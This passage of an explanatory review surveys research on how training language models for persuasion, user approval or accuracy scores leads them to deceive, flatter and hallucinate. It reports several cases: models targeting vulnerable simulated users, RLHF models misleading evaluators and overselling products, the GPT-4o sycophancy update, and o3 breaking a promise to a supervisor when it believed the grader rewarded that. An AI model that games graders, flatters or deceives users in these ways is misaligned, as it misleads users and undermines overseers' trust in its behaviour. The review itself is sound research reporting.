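
Flagged messages became more common in five of the six rows. Llama's social media posts were the exception, winning more often while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but not noticeably more successful.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than this. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales from rejection fine-tuning with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 per cent. The abstract's election figures pair a gain by Llama with a rise in disinformation by Qwen. Only the social media figures, 7.5 per cent more engagement and 188.6 per cent more disinformation, come from one model trained in one way.

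Even that last percentage depends on a very low baseline, since about 17 of 1,024 posts were flagged before training and about 49 after. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, the trained model's rate was again 4.79 per cent, but the untrained model's was 2.70 per cent, so the increase was only 77 per cent. The untrained model had learned from neither audience, so the difference between its two rates is presumably chance. For Llama's sales pitches, the rise from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent is smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches.

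The check for disinformation was also narrow, since GPT-4o only looked for numbers in a message that weren't in the source. This caught a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78 deaths. It would miss a false claim without a number, and would flag a correct figure from outside the source. Such rates depend heavily on what counts as misleading. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), 12.6 per cent of 2,583 emails between AI traders were misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims, although nothing in the set-up was designed to elicit this.

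The results also depended on the audience. The 20 characters came from a collection that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Members of the second audience had only an age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Training for this second audience produced larger gains on average, but election disinformation didn't rise overall, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaign statements increased with both audiences, so these are the most dependable findings.

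El and Zou tested one of their results on real people, who chose between sales pitches Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the later version in 520 of 925 choices (56 per cent), so the gain in persuasiveness was real. El and Zou didn't test whether false claims caused the gain, and the participants didn't spend their own money or use the product afterwards. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalise fabrications.

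### Political persuasion with real people

The best evidence from human audiences comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. An AI fact-checker with web search then assessed 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

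In one part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues used best-of-N selection with belief shift as the proxy. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and the system chose the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies at each turn. For two open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The effect on accuracy is small, but the training signal came from people's beliefs rather than a simulated juror's.

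Other changes had larger effects. The most persuasive of eight instructions was to argue with facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be persuasive. With that instruction, 62 per cent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hadn't said what it changed between the two, so we can't tell whether it had optimised for anything like persuasion.

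Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive options would move opinion by 15.9 points. The model would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent across the study. A person would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims in a conversation instead of about one.

The inaccurate claims may not be what persuaded people. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra persuasive effect once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, people respond to a large amount of apparent evidence, and models make more mistakes when they try to supply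 it.

Later work supports the importance of volume. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems beat elite debaters, including four world champions, but only matched them when limited to human typing speeds and messages of about 50 words. The pattern may not hold for every model. When Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction to use information, Claude and Grok became more persuasive, but GPT models became much less persuasive.

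Changes in people's opinions are also a poor guide to what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on signing it. In a second experiment, arguing from information was one of the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Training a model on signatures might therefore reward it less for piling up doubtful claims, although it could learn to rely on emotional pressure instead.

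### Persuading without deceiving

These studies don't show that a model has to mislead people to persuade them. Logical appeal worked on the Old Bailey juror, and Llama's social media posts won more readers while containing fewer invented numbers. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion didn't change significantly.

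Results from Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that developers can remove much of a model's deception with little loss of task reward, but that removing more of it lowers the reward further. In their house-viewing task, a standard Llama model had a belief misalignment of 0.49 and a task reward of 0.53. Training on filtered examples roughly halved the misalignment, to 0.25, and barely changed the reward (0.52). Reinforcement learning aimed at reducing misalignment brought it down to 0.11, but the reward fell to 0.40. These figures are rough because results varied a lot between conversations.

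Some of the persuasion lost to the penalty was never justified by the truth. If the evidence against a defendant is weak, an honest prosecutor should fail to convince the jury, and a seller who admits that a house has no garage should lose the buyers who need one. Both count as failures when persuasion is measured by belief shift. To tell how much useful persuasion a penalty removes, a developer would have to know when the listener should have changed their mind, and the proxy doesn't contain that information.

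## Models trained on human approval

A chatbot can earn a high rating without changing anyone's mind, because people also like answers that agree with what they already think. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. A model can become sycophantic without developers asking for it, because raters' choices can build their preference for agreement into the proxy.

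### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Raters who can't tell which of two answers is correct have to go by things like tone, detail and whether an answer fits their own opinion. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on agreeable chatbots, reports that Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in 2023 that people and reward models both tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both sometimes picked a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was wrong.

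Training can then turn a slight preference into something the model does almost every time. Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief, and the model can either correct it or agree with it. Thirty per cent of raters know the facts and choose the correction. The rest choose the answer that agrees with the user three times out of four. This false answer therefore wins 52.5 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model gives it a slightly higher score.

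At the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward-model score. With only two possible answers, this gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $w$ is the share of comparisons that the false answer wins. If the model initially gave the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the false answer's share rises to 73 per cent. If it had won 60 per cent of comparisons, its share would rise to 98 per cent. But if 40 per cent of raters had known the facts, it would have won only 45 per cent of comparisons, and training would have cut its share to 12 per cent.

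A real model has far more than two possible answers, and training may stop well short of the optimum. But the calculation shows how raters who are almost evenly split can produce a model that nearly always does the same thing. It also suggests that modestly better-informed raters can reverse the direction of training.

### An assistant that oversells the cheapest product

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training for user satisfaction changed what a shopping assistant told its customers. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech made without regard for the truth.

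In each scenario, a shopper wants a particular feature, such as 5G, and has three products to choose from. The shopper can see the prices but depends on the assistant for everything else. Liang and colleagues varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. They chose that product because finding the feature at the lowest price would please the shopper most, which creates a conflict between pleasing the shopper and telling the truth. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios the product had the feature, in a third it lacked the feature, and in a third the assistant had no information either way. A second AI model then classified the assistant's claims.

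These percentages are for Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after RLHF. When the assistant had no information, the right answer was to say it didn't know.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature: before | Claimed the feature: after | Right answer: before | Right answer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| No information | 20.9 | 84.5 | 62.3 | 9.7 |
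| Product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 61.9 | 25.8 |

Unfounded claims that the product had the feature became four times as common when the assistant had no information, and almost six times as common when its information showed the feature was missing. Averaged over the three conditions, the share of correct answers fell from 71 to 44 per cent. Meanwhile, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 per cent.

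Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model had become confused about the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to a statement being true as its belief, $p$. Their *Bullshit Index* compares this with the model's explicit claim, $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The model's beliefs stayed fairly accurate, but its claims followed them less closely.

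The index can also rise for a model that isn't indifferent to the truth. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it claims "true" whenever its belief is above 50 per cent, it scores 0.13. If the threshold is 10 per cent, it scores 0.48, although its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. RLHF increased explicit claims most where belief was low, so part of the rise may come from a lower threshold for claiming good news, which would also mislead the shopper.

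Some of the misleading answers contained no false statement, so a fact-checker who looked only for false claims would miss them. *Paltering* means using literally true statements to mislead, for example by praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. It became much more common after RLHF, and the associated loss to the shopper nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four kinds of bullshit in the study.

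The size of these effects depended heavily on the shop scenario. Empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, paltering and unverified claims rose by 27 to 58 per cent there, but by only about 4 to 10 per cent on two broader sets of questions. Human judges also often disagreed about which answers contained these faults. The figures in the table are more reliable, because each product either had the feature or didn't. However, they come from a small model and from scenarios designed so that honest answers would disappoint.

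### Convincing evaluators and pleasing users

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied people who judged a model's answers to questions and its computer programs. The training reward was imperfect, and the model became better at convincing the evaluators than at being right. It learned to exploit their weaknesses to persuade them even when it was wrong.

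Wen and colleagues then replaced this reward with one the model earned only if its answer was right or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model had learned to reach the right answer without learning to explain it, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Approval is therefore a poor guide to correctness, since people can accept a convincing error and doubt a correct answer with a weak explanation.

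These evaluators were judging answers as a task, but ordinary users also give feedback, and they may care more about how a conversation makes them feel. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

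That makes the problem hard to find. A developer who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. An average over all users could also look excellent. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often training on real feedback would produce this behaviour. But within six months OpenAI had added real users' feedback to the rewards used to train its most widely used product.

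### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also believes the new signal probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The model's memory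 of earlier conversations also increased sycophancy in some cases.

Before the release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on small groups of real users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts because users approved of it, and later called this the wrong decision.

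The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. If users reward agreement when their ratings train a model, they will also reward it when their ratings test one. A test can reveal over-optimisation only if it measures something the proxy leaves out, as the expert testers did informally.

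On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions because of how the model was behaving. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI then said it would change its release process by adding sycophancy tests, giving more weight to hands-on testing and letting some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B tests looked good. It didn't promise to stop training on the thumbs ratings, and pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

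OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. The evidence that approval can hide a serious fault is much stronger, because the user reactions that persuaded OpenAI to release the model came from people using the sycophantic version.

### How agreement affects users

Sycophancy isn't limited to one faulty update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. They measured how often a model affirmed something that a user had done or planned to do:

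- On general requests for advice, people affirmed the action in 39 per cent of cases, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, all of which the community had answered with a yes, the models still affirmed the writer in 51 per cent of cases.
- On statements describing harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models affirmed the act in 47 per cent of cases.

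The first and third rates count only answers that clearly took a side. For the median model, this left 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 answers about harmful acts. Models therefore affirmed users in a much smaller share of all their answers.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25 per cent more strongly that they had been right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Many participants described sycophantic models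 as "objective" or "fair".

A company that optimised for these ratings would therefore choose the version that left people less willing to make amends. The experiments had no neutral model, because participants tended to interpret neutral answers as support. Some of the difference may come from the disapproving model's criticism, and we can't say how the sycophantic model compares with no conversation.

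Hall and Hart (2026) asked whether AI makes people think less carefully or whether people's wish for approval shapes the AI. Lee reports that 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third, included for comparison, was a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one said they learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful replies. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

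Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, which may differ from what they did learn, and each person had only one conversation about one kind of problem. But people showed a similar preference in another experiment, where they could compare the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

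All three studies concern personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. Models can be much firmer about plain facts. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which users kept repeating the same false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08 to 12.3 per cent of their responses. This range suggests that developers have a good deal of control over this kind of sycophancy.

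### Models that follow the grader

A sycophantic model may have learned only that agreeable answers get high scores. A more capable model could learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because the model behaves exactly as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards that behaviour.

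Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 that the company had saved during a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The test had three steps:

1. They made two copies of the same version of the model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse.
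3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

If a model follows its developers' wishes, it should keep the promise more often when it believes the leadership values honesty. A late version of o3 did the opposite, breaking the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

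Højmark and colleagues tested whether the models had simply become more responsive to any document they trained on. They ran 14 coding evaluations using harmless questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little.

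These graders were automated, none of the tested versions was the finished product, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The results still matter for approval training, because a model that has learned to satisfy its graders could do the same with human raters, giving them whatever looks correct when they can't check an answer.

### When approval makes answers more accurate

Approval training can also make models more truthful. People usually dislike a wrong answer if they notice the error, so their ratings contain information about accuracy. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022, was more truthful than the GPT-3 model it came from. Even in Liang and colleagues' shop, the assistant became more accurate about products that had the feature. The training did harm when the truth was disappointing or the assistant didn't know it.

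The most important condition is probably whether raters can recognise an error. In the two-answer example, raising the share of informed raters from 30 to 40 per cent made training favour the correct answer. Many errors in everyday writing or simple instructions are obvious to anyone, and approval training should reduce them. This training is least reliable for questions people ask because they don't know the answer.

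The timing of feedback also matters. Liang and colleagues trained for immediate satisfaction, so a shopper could give the assistant top marks before finding out that it had lied about the new phone having 5G. Ratings collected after the phone arrived would penalise the lie. Several of the same researchers had earlier proposed an easier alternative called hindsight simulation, which bases feedback on a simulation of what happens next. It could help with purchases, where the outcome soon becomes clear, but is harder to apply to a question about history or a medical answer whose effects take years to appear.

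Replacing approval with a reward for correctness has drawbacks too. Wen and colleagues' model gave more correct answers under that reward, but people were unsure whether to believe its explanations. A score that counts only right answers can also reward guessing. Human ratings are useful for teaching a model to explain itself, provided that something else checks whether the explanation is true. This fits OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, in which the company had long tried to give users answers they liked, and the trouble came when the signal that restrained sycophancy lost influence.

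People don't always reward agreement, either. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave an average trust score of 5.49 to a chatbot that presented both sides, 5.17 to one that reinforced their opinions, and 4.56 to one that opposed them. If this holds more widely, developers could reduce sycophancy without losing users' trust, as long as the model doesn't simply oppose their views.

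Instructions can also help. Lee describes simulated conversations in which users expressed delusions to eight models. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user led to 73.8 per cent fewer answers that affirmed a delusion. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment, however, the benefit of instructions faded as training continued to reward persuasion. The same could happen if developers keep training an instructed model for approval.

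In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the late version of o3 kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, but broke it in most runs when it held a different belief about the grader. A developer who saw only the first set of runs would have had good reason to call the model honest, and no way of knowing that its behaviour depended on that belief.

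## Accuracy scores that reward the wrong thing

Grading a model's answers against known facts avoids the problem of raters who can't recognise an error, but it still leaves room for misinformation. Most tests give zero for both a false answer and "I don't know", so a model that is unsure loses nothing by making something up.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose someone asks the question-answering service when a bridge opened, and the model's best guess has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none otherwise, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and *abstaining*, or declining to answer, earns 0. If the test also deducts three points for an error, guessing earns

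$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

and abstaining, which still earns 0, becomes the better choice.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, however unsure the model is. They propose that tests state a confidence target $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. A three-point penalty corresponds to a target of 75 per cent, and a nine-point penalty to 90 per cent. To score well, a model has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. It is *calibrated* if it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident, and likewise at other levels.

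Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appear on influential leaderboards. Nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, an AI model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under the grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Developers use scores like these to choose data, training methods and which model to release.

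OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all questions. The last two show how many points each model would earn per 100 questions if errors were penalised.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | One point off per error | Three points off per error |
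|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI didn't mean people to use the benchmark for accuracy alone. *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gets many answers right and few wrong, and the benchmark has a separate category for questions a model doesn't attempt.

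*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same argument, repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. With ordinary prompts, GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent of answers right and o4-mini 20.6 per cent. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess because errors would not be penalised, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2 per cent. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it abstained, mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Only about 9 per cent of its extra answers were right, compared with 43 per cent of those it gave when it could abstain.

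### Telling the model how errors will count

In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rule would change which models look best. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree.

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but lowered every model's score. GPT-5's fell from 49 to 42 out of 100, so a company competing on accuracy would have had a reason to leave it out. When each question included a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, including GPT-5's, from 18 to 30.

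The safeguard also raised scores slightly when the stated penalty was zero. That comparison is less informative because the instructions then forbade abstaining. The model instead chose the better of its two answers, and a second attempt would be expected to help a little.

Even with the rule stated, the models were poor at judging when to answer. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at three and nine points all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by refusing every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold in tests and still guess freely in ordinary conversation.

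### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A system can predict its target accurately and still mislead people if the target isn't what they care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the designers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs. Sick people usually cost more to treat, and insurers already have the cost data.

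The algorithm predicted costs well. Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of qualifying patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

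To correct this, the researchers worked with the software's manufacturer to make the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost. This cut the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84 per cent. Recorded illness is also a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, but it is much closer to need than spending is. Hospitals were misled because they read the original algorithm's forecast of spending as a measure of need.

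Language models begin with a similar mismatch. In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers train a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human text. If people often repeat a mistake, a model that predicts their writing well will repeat it too. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model answered 58 per cent of them truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same type, as we would expect if they were better at imitating human text.

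Later training has reduced this problem. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pretraining, but much better after RLHF. Kalai and colleagues also list common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that later training reduces. However, high scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA became hard to interpret in 2025, when Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja found that simple rules could pick the right option almost 80 per cent of the time without using the question. The benchmark's creators then produced a new version.

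A model trained on error-free text would still make errors, because it has to fill gaps in what it has read. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the task of writing statements with the task of sorting statements into valid ones and random errors, given equal numbers of each. For a calibrated model, when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting. A model can learn to sort spellings almost perfectly because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

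Their theorem gives an estimate for such arbitrary facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses Alan Turing's method of treating the share of items that appear once in a sample as the approximate chance that the next item will be new. A model that has learned how often people state birthdays will also state them for unfamiliar people, and with 365 dates to choose from, it will usually be wrong.

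A finished product can still avoid false answers. The theorem covers pretrained models that reproduce the patterns of their training text, and later training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes anything up, but it isn't much use for questions outside its list.

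### The look of legal reasoning

A third kind of score measures things that usually accompany accuracy. The legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward*, whose proxy score climbed while its true reward stayed flat, earned that score from citations, legal terms and length. The researchers had told the model, Qwen3-8B, to end each reply with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". On 320 test questions, it mostly stopped doing so:

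| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Right answers, as a share of answers given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The proxy rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, but the system cut every reply off at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). By the second half of training, the replies nearly reached this limit. The answer line came last, so it often didn't fit. The researchers can't tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or had run out of room, and suggest repeating the test with a higher limit. The model's better record when it did answer is based on only about 35 replies, so it may be due to chance.

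The true reward, which gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, fell only slightly during this collapse, from about 0.10 per question before training to 0.03 after. Plain accuracy fell sharply. A three-point penalty for errors would make the training look like a great success, with the score rising from −0.70 to −0.04, because the model now answered so few questions that it was rarely wrong.

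The citations had a similar problem. In a separate set of 84 replies, the researchers' software found 12 case names, all of which passed an automatic plausibility check. *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times, and *Bowers v. Hardy* closely resembles the real Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The researchers warn against calling any of these names fabrications before someone looks them up, since the software shortened names and some of the cases may be real. But the plausibility check can't distinguish real cases from false ones.

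Another of their warning measures scored how lawyerly a reply looked, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. As the replies grew longer, the measure reached its maximum and could no longer distinguish between them. The researchers recommend putting the answer first, counting only citations that a case database confirms, and rewarding correctness. The reward for correctness has to be large, because the proxy gave a bare "Answer: Yes" about −1.1 and a typical reply late in training 1.0. A right answer would need to earn more than about two extra points for a short reply to compete.

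The experiment used one model, one training run and a deliberately flawed proxy. AI judges can make a milder version of the same mistake without a deliberate flaw. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether AI agents had completed customer-service tasks. With general instructions, the judge passed 17.3 per cent of the failed attempts. Instructions developed from attempts with known outcomes cut this to 11.5 per cent, a difference of only three cases. Quinn and colleagues argue for reporting these false passes separately from the judge's overall accuracy. A false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail usually only leads to another attempt.

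### When penalties teach a model to refuse

Using Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule as a training reward can teach a model to refuse questions it would usually get right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of easy questions right and 20 per cent of hard ones, and the training data contains equal numbers of each. With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, answering an easy question earns 0.6 points on average and answering a hard one loses 2.2. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But answering everything loses 0.8 points per question on average, so early training pushes the model towards refusing in general, and it may start refusing easy questions before it learns to tell them from hard ones.

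Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of short factual questions on which answering everything would lose points. They tested it on 500 separate questions of a kind it usually got right. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100 per cent to under 1 per cent. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In paired runs where the hard questions had no effect on the reward, it kept answering.

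The KL penalty, which should hold a model near its base policy, doesn't prevent this. If $p$ is the probability of answering, both the push from the reward and the pull from the KL penalty are proportional to

$$p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is one half but about 0.008 when $p$ is 0.008, so both forces weaken as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, collapsed just as quickly and began to recover only after about 6,000 steps.

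This doesn't always happen. Che and colleagues note that other researchers have reduced false answers with a one-point penalty without causing runaway refusal, perhaps because their training questions were easier on average. But *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse even with a one-point penalty. Early in training, many groups of attempts contained only wrong answers and refusals, and in those groups refusing always scored above average. Even a successful penalty suits only one level of risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains a single model to follow whatever confidence target the question states, and reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities.

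Che and colleagues' own remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, $c$. The developer decides afterwards how confident an answer must be before users see it. The reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With this reward, the share of questions that the small model would answer rose from 47 per cent to about 80 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they haven't shown that the method works for confidence that a model states in words.

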